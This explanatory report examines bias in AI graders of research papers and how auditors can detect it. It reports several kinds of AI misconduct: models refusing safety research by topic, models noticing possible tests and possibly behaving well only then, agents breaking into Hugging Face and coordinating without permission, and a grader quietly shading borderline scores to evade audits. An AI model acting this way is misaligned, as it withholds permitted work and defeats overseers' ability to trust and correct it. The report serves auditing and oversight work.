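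Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having models judge choices instead of prose. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a setting, from a fixed list of 200, and did this 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four criteria, without knowing which model had chosen each set. Each model's choices were still recognisable, and a simple classifier identified the model behind a set about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

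Seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its sets among the best. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's choices, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores.

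The same check would help explain why Astra rated its own papers favourably. If other capable judges also placed them first, the papers were probably better, but if only Astra did, leniency is more likely.

When Chae and colleagues let the amount of self-preference differ between judges, they found no significant average preference, but individual judges varied by roughly half a point on the seven-point scale. Some favoured their own sets and others were biased against them. An audit therefore has to test the grader in use, because an average near zero across ten models could include one with a sizeable bias.

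### Labels that say who wrote the work

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge whether it was scoring "your own selection" or one by "another language model". Half of these labels were false. They paired sets that a judge had scored almost equally without labels, then had it score each set three times under both labels. Judges scored sets 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when the label was "your own". The true source had no detectable effect on the scores.

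All ten models gave higher scores under the "your own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the scores of work labelled as its own by 0.28 points and left the rest almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 instead lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's by 0.34 points. Six of the ten did both. An auditor who looked only for inflated scores on a model's own work would miss a grader like GPT-5.5.

The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, and these results are the most relevant to a research grader. Each of the ten models wrote nine proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges then scored them from 1 to 10. The table shows how much a score changed when the proposal was labeled as the judge's own instead of another model's.

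| Criterion | Change in score, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Overall | +0.20 |
| Novelty | +0.24 |
| Excitement | +0.21 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.05, too small to tell from zero |
| Feasibility | −0.12 |

A fifth of a point is less than half the run-to-run noise that Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured in their steadier graders, so nobody could detect it in a single score. It became visible only because the same proposals received scores under both labels. Averaging the four separate criteria would also hide part of the advantage seen in the overall score, because feasibility scores fell.

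Labelling work with a model's real name also brings in that model's reputation. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf and colleagues, 2025) swapped the labels on blog posts by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Gemini's rate of preferring posts labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%. The share of votes for Claude's own posts fell from 60% under their true label to 18% under Gemini's name. The models dated from 2025, and their reputations could easily have changed since. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by never naming a model.

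These results establish conditional bias but not shading, because the models could have learned a preference for the label in training. Labels can also reach a grader by accident. For example, a system that asks a model to revise its own draft and then score it tells the model that the work is its own.

### Looking for sabotage in research work

A model that deliberately shaded scores would be working against its task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would deliberately work against their task when helping with safety research. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, gave each model the role of a research assistant inside a leading AI company.

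Each scenario combined a research goal, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, with an activity, such as summarising the results of training experiments. In some scenarios the research would change the assistant itself, and in others a different model. Another AI system played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's commands. It had instructions to create situations in which the assistant might quietly underperform, but nobody told the assistant to underperform.

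The team found no confirmed sabotage. An AI judge flagged a small share of the transcripts, and human reviewers concluded that all the flagged transcripts they checked were false alarms. In most of these, the assistant had done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification. The reviewers are probably right about these transcripts, but a shaded score would look much the same to them.

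The two newer Claude models often refused to help at all. Their refusals depended on the goal of the research, and whether the research would change the assistant itself made no overall difference. For example, both models balked at work that would reduce models' autonomy or their willingness to report wrongdoing. Open refusal is easy to see and is not sabotage. But a research grader with similar objections might refuse to score some proposals, and an auditor who analysed only the completed scores would miss this, so refusals by topic are worth counting alongside the scores.

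Souly and colleagues also measured how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 13% of cases without written reasoning and 17% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 in 27% and 36%. GPT-5 never did, but the team couldn't read its reasoning. When asked directly, the Claude models could usually distinguish the sabotage scenarios from records of real programming work, so a model that behaves well only when it detects a possible test could have passed.

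The researchers acknowledge that a model might hold back until it was confident it wouldn't be noticed, or until a condition they hadn't tested arose. They covered a limited set of scenarios, and none of the activities they describe is scoring papers or proposals. All four models have newer successors. The results are some evidence that the models aren't ready to sabotage safety research at the first opportunity, but little evidence about whether they would make small, consistent changes to scores.

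AI agents have coordinated outside a planned test of coordination. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They had built an unauthorised message board, and they took unauthorised actions to help one another. The incident shows that separate agents can organise themselves without permission, but it did not involve graders coordinating their scores.

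## How a small change in score alters which research is chosen

A shift of a few tenths of a point does harm only if it changes a decision. How often that happens depends on the rule that turns scores into decisions and on how many papers score near the cutoff.

### Two worked examples

Suppose two equally good papers compete for one place, and the higher score wins. Each score is the paper's quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the grader is fair, each paper has a 50% chance of winning. Now suppose the grader adds 0.3 points to paper A's score.

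The difference between the scores, A minus B, now averages 0.3 points. The noise in both scores contributes to its standard deviation, which is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 points. Paper A wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

chance that A wins = Φ(0.3 / 1.41) = Φ(0.21) ≈ 58%

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies to the left of a point z standard deviations above its mean. Over 100 such contests, the favoured papers would win about eight more than they should.

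The same 0.3 points have a larger effect when the scores are less noisy. If the organiser grades each paper four times and averages the results, the noise halves and A's chance rises to about 66%. With 16 gradings it reaches 80%. Averaging reduces the noise that would sometimes have let B win, but it leaves the added 0.3 points in place. It therefore makes shading easier to detect, but also more effective until someone checks for it.

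Most conferences and funders choose from a large pool. Suppose a venue accepts the top quarter and that the scores of all applicants follow a normal curve. A quarter of the curve lies more than 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, so that is the cutoff. An applicant whose score is a random draw from this curve has a 25% chance. If the grader raises that applicant's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the chance becomes

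1 − Φ(0.674 − 0.2) = 1 − Φ(0.474) ≈ 32%

This calculation assumes that the grader favours only one applicant, or very few, so the cutoff stays the same. The standard deviation here is the spread of all the applicants' scores, which includes real differences in quality as well as noise. The applicant is average only in the sense that nobody knows anything about the work in advance. A paper of exactly average quality starts with a lower chance, because only noise in the scores can lift it into the top quarter. If noise makes up half the variance of the scores, the same boost raises its chance from 17% to 25%.

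### Equal and unequal shifts

If the grader instead raises every paper's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the cutoff rises by the same amount. The top quarter still contains the same papers, and each paper's chance stays at 25%. But a venue that keeps its bar fixed at 0.674 and accepts every paper above it would accept 32% of the pool.

In Guo's study, updating Claude Opus from one version to another moved about half the papers across a fixed accept line, but the two versions' decisions mostly matched when each accepted its own top 30%.

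A fixed share gives this protection only if one grader scores the whole pool. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a model, used by the Swiss National Science Foundation and others, in which each reviewer has a separate offset for strictness or leniency. If a harsh grader scores half the proposals and a lenient one scores the rest, each offset shifts only part of the pool, so the harsh grader's proposals lose places to the lenient grader's.

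A shift that favours some papers over others changes decisions under both rules. In the invented audit, a grader took half a point off each of 40 papers on one topic and added a tenth of a point to each of the other 200. Suppose the two groups are equally good, scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the venue accepts the 60 highest-scoring papers. With fair grading, the venue would accept about 10 of the 40. The gap of 0.6 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, reduces that to about 6, and the other group gets about 54 places.

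The topic loses about four of its ten places. Those places go to the other 200 papers, whose acceptance rate rises only from 25% to 27%.

### Papers near the cutoff

The effect of a shift also depends on how good the paper is. The table shows the effect of an extra 0.3 points when the cutoff is fixed and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Quality of the paper | Chance of acceptance | Chance with 0.3 points added | Change in percentage points |
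|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points below the cutoff | 2% | 4% | +2 |
| 1 point below | 16% | 24% | +8 |
| At the cutoff | 50% | 62% | +12 |
| 1 point above | 84% | 90% | +6 |
| 2 points above | 98% | 99% | +1 |

A grader that could guess the cutoff might shade only the scores of papers close to it. This would change many of the same decisions while leaving most scores unchanged, so the average over all papers would barely move.

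Many papers at real venues lie in this region. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 27,142 submissions to ICLR from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 10,416 had an average reviewer score within half a standard deviation of the score that gave a paper an even chance of acceptance. Acceptance rose from about 12% to 86% across that range, so a tenth of a standard deviation went with a difference of about 7 percentage points on average. A single grader has less influence when its score is one of four, because only a quarter of any shift in its score reaches the average.

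Grant proposal scores cluster in the same way. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) notes that proposals around a funding line often have similar or even identical scores, and that the statistical evidence for a difference between neighbours is often weak. Either noise or shading could determine the order of two such proposals, and the scores would look the same in both cases.

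*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) also provides some field evidence, using a detector to identify reviews that people had written with AI help at ICLR 2024. These reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, than human reviews of the same papers. The team then matched papers on similar topics that had identical scores from all but one reviewer. When the remaining review was AI-assisted, the acceptance rate was 3.1 percentage points higher. The difference was 4.9 percentage points for borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6.

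The pattern fits the table, but the increase in acceptance looks large to have come from 0.14 extra points on one review, which add less than 0.04 to an average of four. The reviews' wording may also have persuaded the area chairs, or the matched papers may have differed in ways the team couldn't observe. Chance could also explain part of the increase, since both estimates are only moderately significant (p = 0.024).

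Larger shifts, some up and some down, can change many more decisions. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates how far each ICLR reviewer's overall rating is from what the reviewing community would give for the same judgements on the separate criteria. The median gap was about 0.8 points on a 0–10 scale. In a simulation that accepted the top 29% by average score, removing these gaps changed 16% of decisions. Some of the gaps may be justified, because a reviewer can notice something that the criteria leave out. Unlike the simulation, area chairs don't apply a strict cutoff to the average score.

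### An experiment with AI-use statements

In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (November 2026), Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues traced the effect of a small score penalty on simulated decisions. ICLR 2027 requires every submission to include a section on how its authors used AI. The researchers changed only the text of that section in 150 of these submissions, so any consistent difference between the ratings of two versions of a submission must come from that text.

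The researchers wrote up to nine versions of a statement about AI use for each paper, basing most of the wording on real statements. In the baseline version, the authors declared that they had used no AI. Three versions described AI assistance, one with writing, one with code and one with the research itself. In the research-agent version, AI tools had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, and the authors had reviewed each step. Three more versions named the agent as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In the most extreme version, AI had done everything.

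Six AI reviewers gave the papers overall ratings from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Five were language models: Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Argon, 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash from Google. These five gave only a rating in some runs and wrote a review before rating in others. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Each reviewer rated every version assigned to it twice per setting, for a total of 23,652 reviews at about 5.8 cents each.

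Statements about AI assistance had no statistically significant effect on average ratings. The changes from the no-AI version ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points, and the confidence intervals rule out average penalties larger than about 0.21 points. But when the statement credited AI with all the work, every reviewer gave lower ratings, by between 0.22 points (Haiku, after a written review) and 4.12 points (Flash, giving only a rating).

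The research-agent statement led Jev, Sonnet and Argon to give significantly lower ratings, but not Haiku, Flash or Pro. When asked for a rating alone, Flash did give significantly lower ratings if the agent was named as ChatGPT, but not if it was named as Claude or Gemini.

To see which penalties would change decisions, Leysen and colleagues simulated a venue where one AI reviewer rates every paper and the top-rated 27.4% are accepted, the same share as at ICLR 2026. All the papers started with the no-AI statement. The researchers then switched one accepted paper at a time to the research-agent statement and checked whether it was still accepted. Because the reviewers aren't perfectly consistent, some papers would be rejected on a second review even if their statement stayed the same. The researchers used the second no-AI review to measure how often this happened and subtracted that rate.

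| Reviewer and setting | Average change in rating | Extra rejections among accepted papers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, most likely rating | −0.11 | 13 |
| Jev, expected rating | −0.44 | 77 |
| Argon, rating alone | −0.48 | 16 |
| Argon, after a written review | −0.32 | 8 |
| Sonnet, rating alone | −0.19 | 18 |
| Sonnet, after a written review | −0.13 | 10, not significant |
| Haiku, Flash and Pro, all settings | −0.14 to +0.03, none significant | at most 4, none significant |

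The two results for Jev come from the same reviews. Jev returns a probability for each possible rating, so the team could use either the most likely rating or the expected rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Jev gives a paper a 75% chance of deserving an 8 and a 25% chance of deserving a 6. The most likely rating is 8 and the expected rating is 7.5. If the AI-use statement changes the probabilities to 55% and 45%, the most likely rating is still 8, but the expected rating falls to 7.1.

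On the coarse reading, most papers therefore kept their rating, and any that dropped usually tied with papers at the boundary. On the fine reading, the expected rating took 111 different values, so few papers tied. Many accepted papers were just above the cutoff, and the statement lowered the expected rating of 144 of the 150 papers. In one run of the simulation, 33 of the 41 accepted papers lost their places on the fine reading, compared with 6 on the coarse one.

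Argon's average penalty when it gave only a rating was slightly larger than Jev's on the fine reading, yet it caused about a fifth as many extra rejections. Argon lowered its rating for 44 papers, raised it for 8 and left the rest unchanged. An auditor who knows only the average penalty can't distinguish these cases.

No real review form accepts a rating of 7.1, and Leysen and colleagues present such a fine scale as hypothetical. But organisers get a fine scale whenever they average repeated gradings or combine scores from many rubric questions into a total. Whether a penalty then rejects as many papers as in the hypothetical case depends on how evenly the grader applies it and how closely the papers' scores cluster around the cutoff.

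The simulation changed one paper at a time, which exaggerates the effect if many authors disclose the same thing. If every paper included the research-agent statement and every score fell by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. Of the 160 real statements the team read, 24 described agentic work, so authors who disclose it are in the minority for now.

The penalty may not be a bias, since a careful reviewer might have reason to doubt experiments that an AI ran. Leysen and colleagues reply that the AI reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data, when doubt should have led them to examine the work more closely. This is reasonable, but human experts might also mark such papers down, and the study had no human reviewers for comparison. Nothing in the results suggests that the AI reviewers had a deliberate aim.

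The study is preliminary and under review for a workshop. All the papers came from one conference, none of the reviewers came from OpenAI, and the study used only one wording for each level of AI use. The research-agent statement was plainer than most real ones. The language models worked at low reasoning effort, and most did almost no reasoning when they gave only a rating. More reasoning might shrink the penalty or make the models attend more to the statement.

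### Small losses over a research programme

A research programme makes decisions like these repeatedly. A project may need a good score for its proposal, another for its pilot results and a third when the team asks for more time. Suppose the noise is 1 point and independent at each stage, and the project would have a 50% chance of passing each one under a fair grader, but the actual grader takes off 0.3 points every time. The chance of passing each stage falls to 38%, and the chance of passing all three falls from 12.5% to 5.6%. The shading eliminates more than half of the projects that would have passed under a fair grader, although each decision looks like an ordinary close call.

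*The big consequences of small biases* (Day, 2015) simulated a grant competition between preferred and non-preferred investigators. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Simulation of Peer Review Sheds Light on Bias in Grant Funding*, each group had 1,000 applications of statistically identical quality, and three imperfect reviewers scored them. When bias made up about 2% of the score, the groups' scores differed significantly, and at 3% their funding did too. A larger simulation would have found significant differences at a smaller bias. Bias also lowered the average quality of the funded work. Day pointed out that someone who misses a first grant may lack the preliminary data for a second, but the simulation as the hospital describes it covers only one competition.

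*The Consequences of Peer Review Bias for Academic Careers* (Watve, 2026) models the longer-run effects of a small reviewer bias. Two researchers are equally able, but one works at an elite institution and the other does not, and reviewers accept the non-elite researcher's papers slightly less often. Publications improve the chance of funding, and funding leads to more publications. After four to five simulated years, the gap in output was roughly proportional to the bias if competition for funding was mild or funders gave little weight to publication records. When competition was intense and funders gave records heavy weight, a 10% bias produced a much larger gap.

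Watve concludes that biased review probably causes much of the concentration of science in elite institutions. Watve's model can't show this, because many of its parameters haven't been measured. It does show that small losses can compound when past success strongly affects the next decision. Other simulations offer little help, since *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* found that most had studied random errors and few had studied systematic bias.

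Later review can partly offset a lowered score if a different grader scores the rejected work fairly. A paper with a 25% chance at each of three venues has a 58% chance of getting in somewhere, if the attempts are independent. If the first grader lowers the paper's score by 0.2 standard deviations and the other two are fair, this chance falls only to about 55%. If all three lower it by the same amount, perhaps because the venues use the same model, the chance falls to 47%. Real attempts are not independent, because a weak paper remains weak, so resubmission helps less than these figures suggest.

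Researchers disagree about how many rejected papers reappear elsewhere. Ibrahim and colleagues found a later record for about 70% of the rejected papers they traced, but *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that 71.2% of 24,900 rejected ICLR submissions never reappeared on a preprint server or in any other indexed venue. Part of the gap arises because Ibrahim and colleagues concentrated on borderline papers, which are more likely to succeed elsewhere, and differences in how the teams searched may explain some of the rest. Until somebody reconciles the two figures, an auditor shouldn't assume that good papers usually recover from a wrongful rejection.

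A rejection can also hurt a paper's chances at later venues. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) describes resubmission bias, in which reviewers who know that another venue rejected a paper judge it more harshly on average. ICLR publishes its rejections, so a shaded score that leads to rejection there could lower the scores that honest reviewers give the paper elsewhere.

Replication mostly corrects scores that are too high. If a grader inflates the score of a weak result, another team can repeat the experiment and find that it fails. If the grader scores a good proposal so low that it isn't chosen, there is no result to repeat. A company that uses one AI grader for all its internal proposals may also have nowhere else to send a rejected one, and regrading with the same model would apply the same penalty again. In alignment research, even inflated results may go uncorrected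 because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the decisive test may be too dangerous to run.

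## Choosing what to compare the grader's scores with

Later events often don't reveal that a score was wrong, so an auditor usually has to compare it with something else. The five main candidates are new scores from human experts, a second grading of the same paper with one irrelevant feature changed, test papers whose flaws or merits the auditor already knows, later outcomes such as replication, and scores from other AI models.

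All of them can be wrong too. If an auditor suspects a grader of marking down one topic, the comparison measures

measured gap = grader's bias against the topic − reference's bias against the topic + noise

### What every comparison needs

Suppose a grader scores papers on one topic 0.6 points below equally good papers on other topics. If unbiased experts rescore all the papers, the auditor will find that the grader underrates the topic by about 0.6 points relative to the experts. If the experts share half of the grader's bias, this gap shrinks to 0.3 points. If they share all of it, the gap disappears and the auditor clears a biased grader. Experts who overrate the topic by 0.3 points make a fair grader look biased against it.

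Random mistakes in the reference do less harm because they only add scatter, whose effect shrinks as the auditor adds papers. A reference can therefore be quite inaccurate and still useful, as long as its errors are unrelated to the suspected bias. If they are related, the auditor can't tell whether the grader is biased by checking for a gap between its scores and the reference.

The auditor also needs a random sample of everything the grader scored. If a funder rescores only the proposals it accepted, the sample leaves out any that a shading grader pushed below the cutoff. The result may be right about the accepted proposals, but the auditor can't reliably apply it to the rest. The auditor can sample some topics more heavily than others, provided the analysis weights the papers to correct for their different chances of selection.

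Finally, the grader must be unable to tell which work the auditor will check. Otherwise the result may describe only how it behaves during audits, as the peer-preservation tests showed for some models. The auditor can prevent this by having the grader score everything and recording the scores before drawing the sample. This works when humans or other models rescore the papers afterwards, but not for altered papers or planted test papers, because the grader has to score those as part of the test.

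### Blind regrading by human experts

Human experts can rescore any paper, so comparing the grader's scores with theirs can reveal both severity and a bias against a topic. In blind regrading, the experts don't see the grader's score or, where possible, the feature suspected of biasing it. An organiser can hide an author's name but not a paper's topic.

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared these experts' ratings of 45 papers with ratings from GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model now well behind the frontier. The experts and the model rated each paper on seven criteria, using percentiles from 0 to 100 relative to serious recent research in the same area. The model received the paper and the rubric in a single prompt and had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before scoring.

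Pairs of experts' overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.43, which measures how similarly they ordered the papers. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average, but this comparison favors the model because an average of about two experts' ratings is less noisy than one expert's. After adjusting for this, Klotzbücher and colleagues got 0.44, so the model agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. These figures are rough because there were so few papers, and the 95% confidence interval for pairs of experts runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

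The model was also more lenient than the experts, by 6.4 points on average. The published errors imply that the differences between the model's scores and the experts' had a standard deviation of about 14 points. The standard error of the average difference is therefore 14/√45 ≈ 2.1 points, so the leniency is clear. A 5-point penalty on one topic (half a point out of 10) would have been much harder to see, because even if half the papers had been on that topic, the standard error of the gap between them and the rest would have been about 4.2 points.

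Klotzbücher and colleagues also found that the model pulled ratings towards the middle of the scale, which they attribute to training that discourages extreme outputs. Some of this would happen anyway, because an expert's most extreme ratings tend to contain the largest errors, so a second opinion will usually be more moderate. This compression can look like bias. If a grader's ratings rise by only half a point for each point of real quality, a topic whose papers are 10 points better than average will seem to have been marked down by 5.

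On open science, which covers practices such as sharing data, the model rated papers 17 points lower than the experts did. But the experts' ratings on this criterion were uncorrelated with one another (−0.03). The experts may all have given higher scores than the model while disagreeing about which papers were better. The gap would show an auditor that the model applies the criterion differently from the experts, but not that it misjudged any particular paper.

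The Unjournal had selected these papers as potentially important, so the results may not apply to ordinary submissions. The model's training data may also have included some of the papers or discussions of them.

The main cost is the experts' time. Klotzbücher and colleagues say the model costs several dollars per paper and human review is orders of magnitude more expensive. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND found that AI graders sometimes matched or beat people at less than a thousandth of the cost. However, those people were nonexperts marking essays and answers about biology in a small pilot, and the researchers still treat expert grading as the gold standard.

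Experts can also be less accurate than the grader they are checking. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts. Without knowing which reviews were which, another AI model and a group of former journal editors preferred the AI reviews. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. The study compared written reviews, so it doesn't show who gives better scores. Even if AI models score better, human scores remain useful to an auditor who suspects deliberate bias, because the experts' mistakes are unlikely to serve the grader's aim.

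That advantage disappears if the experts use the grader to do their work. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) cites estimates that 15% to 21% of reviews at recent top venues show signs of AI assistance, and notes that detection is unreliable. If a fifth of the reference scores were copies of the grader's, a gap of 0.6 points would shrink to 0.48. Reviewers who used AI only for wording wouldn't cause this. Still, an auditor has reason to commission new scores under supervision instead of reusing a conference's old ones.

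### The same paper with one feature changed

An auditor can avoid the need for anyone else's judgement by having the grader score two versions of a paper that differ in one irrelevant feature, such as the author's name. Subtracting one score from the other gives

difference = effect of the changed feature + difference in noise

The paper's quality, the grader's severity and the grader's honest preferences about that paper affect both scores equally, so they cancel out. Each paper serves as its own control, and the disagreement between honest graders, which adds a lot of scatter to a comparison with human experts, does not affect this comparison.

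*The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, by Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), used this design to test whether judges react to other people's opinions. An AI model answered a factual question, read answers attributed to six named people, and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5. In the blind condition they saw only the question and the answer, and in the informed condition they also saw what the six people had said. The rated answer was identical in both conditions, so any consistent change in its rating came from the judge. *Context Over Content* used the same design, but what changed was a note about consequences.

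The six judges reacted differently. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ones when they were wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. For the four open-weight judges, Guerra and colleagues estimated effects of +0.64, −0.33, −0.24 and −0.01 on the scale of their statistical model. These average about +0.02, so an auditor who looked only at that average would have concluded that the judges ignored the other opinions.

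An auditor could give a research grader the same test by submitting papers with and without the authors' names, or with and without other reviewers' scores. The extra gradings are cheap, at about 6 cents each in the experiment on AI-use statements. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which four models rated 330 economics papers with the authors' names removed or replaced. The models reportedly gave higher ratings to papers attributed to prominent men and elite institutions, though Reinstein and colleagues marked these details as still needing a check.

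The design works only for features that the auditor thinks to test and can change without altering the research, which rules out a paper's topic. Sometimes it is also unclear whether a feature is irrelevant. Guerra and colleagues accept that other people's answers may help a judge assess an answer, so a changed rating could be an improvement. The difference between two scores also doesn't show which was right.

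Altered papers can reveal that the grader is being tested. If a paper lists one group's names but cites another group's papers as "our earlier work", a capable grader may detect the mismatch. A grader that sees both versions in one session could also make its scores match. The auditor needs to change every related clue and have the versions graded in separate sessions, preferably mixed in with ordinary work.

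### Papers with known flaws or merit

Test papers show whether a grader's scores track quality at all. Guerra and colleagues had four open-weight judges rate one correct and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 factual questions. Without an answer key, correct answers averaged 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32, and the judges gave 73.3% of correct answers a 4 or 5. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, and the share rose to 97.5%. The judges were small models, but research graders may have the same problem, since they seldom have a key. When a grader scores good and bad work closer together, there is less difference between its honest scores and its shaded ones.

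For research, an auditor can plant errors in sound papers, as Biswas and colleagues did to test the AAAI reviews. The auditor can also use papers that their authors later withdrew. Reinstein and colleagues report that Zhang and Abernethy used such papers to test whether models could find critical problems. To look for bias, the auditor could plant the same kind of error in papers on different topics and compare how many points the grader takes off. If it takes off 2 points on most topics but only 1 on a favoured topic, the difference needs explaining, although the error might matter less in that topic.

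Planting an error in a paper takes expert work, because the error has to be serious, plausible and free of side effects. The grader may also have memorized published and withdrawn papers during training. Papers of known merit are even harder to find, because most papers that everyone agrees are excellent are famous, and nobody knows the true quality of an ordinary good paper to within half a point.

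If a grader gives high scores to papers with fatal errors, that is strong evidence that something is wrong. Low scores on those papers are much weaker evidence that the grader is sound, because a grader that deliberately shades borderline papers could still mark down the obviously broken ones, and doing so would help it avoid detection.

### Later outcomes

An outcome such as a successful replication is attractive as a reference because it comes from outside the grading process. It can show whether a grader's high scores went to results that held up. But repeating an experiment can cost as much as the original, and the answer may take years. Replication also tests only whether a result is true, so even a trivial result can replicate perfectly.

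Citation counts are easier to collect, but Thelwall (2025) points out that they are no help with recent papers, capture just one of the three usual aspects of quality, and mean little in parts of the humanities, arts and social sciences. Thelwall instead compared ChatGPT's scores for 107,212 British journal articles with the average quality scores of the departments that produced them. These averages could reveal a bias against a department, but not against one topic within it.

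Klotzbücher and colleagues plan to use the journals that eventually publish their papers as an outside check on predictions by humans and models. They call these outcomes verifiable but not a measure of true quality. The journals' reviewers may share the model's preferences.

The grader's scores can also influence the outcome. A high score may get a paper a conference talk, which brings citations that then appear to confirm the score. Rejected proposals usually have no outcome, so an auditor can't estimate how many good ones the grader marked down unless the funder also supports a few randomly chosen proposals that scored below the funding cutoff.

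### Scores from other AI models

Other models can rescore every paper within hours. Averaging their scores reduces independent noise but doesn't remove a bias they share. If five models grade papers on a favoured topic and four of them add 0.5 points to each score, the panel's average will be 0.4 points too high, ignoring noise.

| Grader | Error in its score | Difference from the panel's average |
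|---|---|---|
| Each of the four biased graders | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| The honest grader | 0 | −0.4 |

If four of the five graders share an upward bias, an auditor who looks for outliers will suspect the honest one. Comparing each grader with the average of the other four makes this worse, because the honest grader is then 0.5 points below that average and each biased grader is only about 0.13 above it. Using the median doesn't help either, because it lies among the biased scores whenever most of the panel is biased.

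The same problem arises without deliberate bias because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models answering a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

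Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to grading research. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Some of that correlation comes from the method, because any error in the human rating affects both models' differences. The same will happen when an auditor compares several models with one human reviewer.

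How many independent opinions does such a panel contain? If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the usual estimate is

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

When ρ is zero, ten judges count as ten. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel counts as more than two independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to models judging how one sentence relates to another, using the majority view of 100 people as the reference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to judges choosing the better of two answers.

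| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |

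Judges can agree unanimously and still be wrong, because they can share the same errors. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and estimating their error rates, but this recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and small open-weight judges was only 0.07. Adding the small models to the three frontier judges made the panel more independent but lowered the accuracy of its majority vote on the same test from 93.3% to 91.5%. An auditor might accept that loss, because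 scoring more papers reduces the effect of random errors but not of shared ones.

A different kind of model may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev, the decision model also used in the experiment on AI-use statements, with ordinary language models. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. A second company's decision model also had correlated errors on six of seven tests that used ordered grades. The paper can't identify the cause, which may partly be unstated conventions among the human raters.

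None of these studies used scores for research papers, and most of the tasks had an accepted right answer. Shared errors could be larger or smaller on less clear-cut questions. The effective number depends only on correlations, so it can't detect a shared tendency to score too high or too low. Five models that each added half a point to every score could still count as five independent judges.

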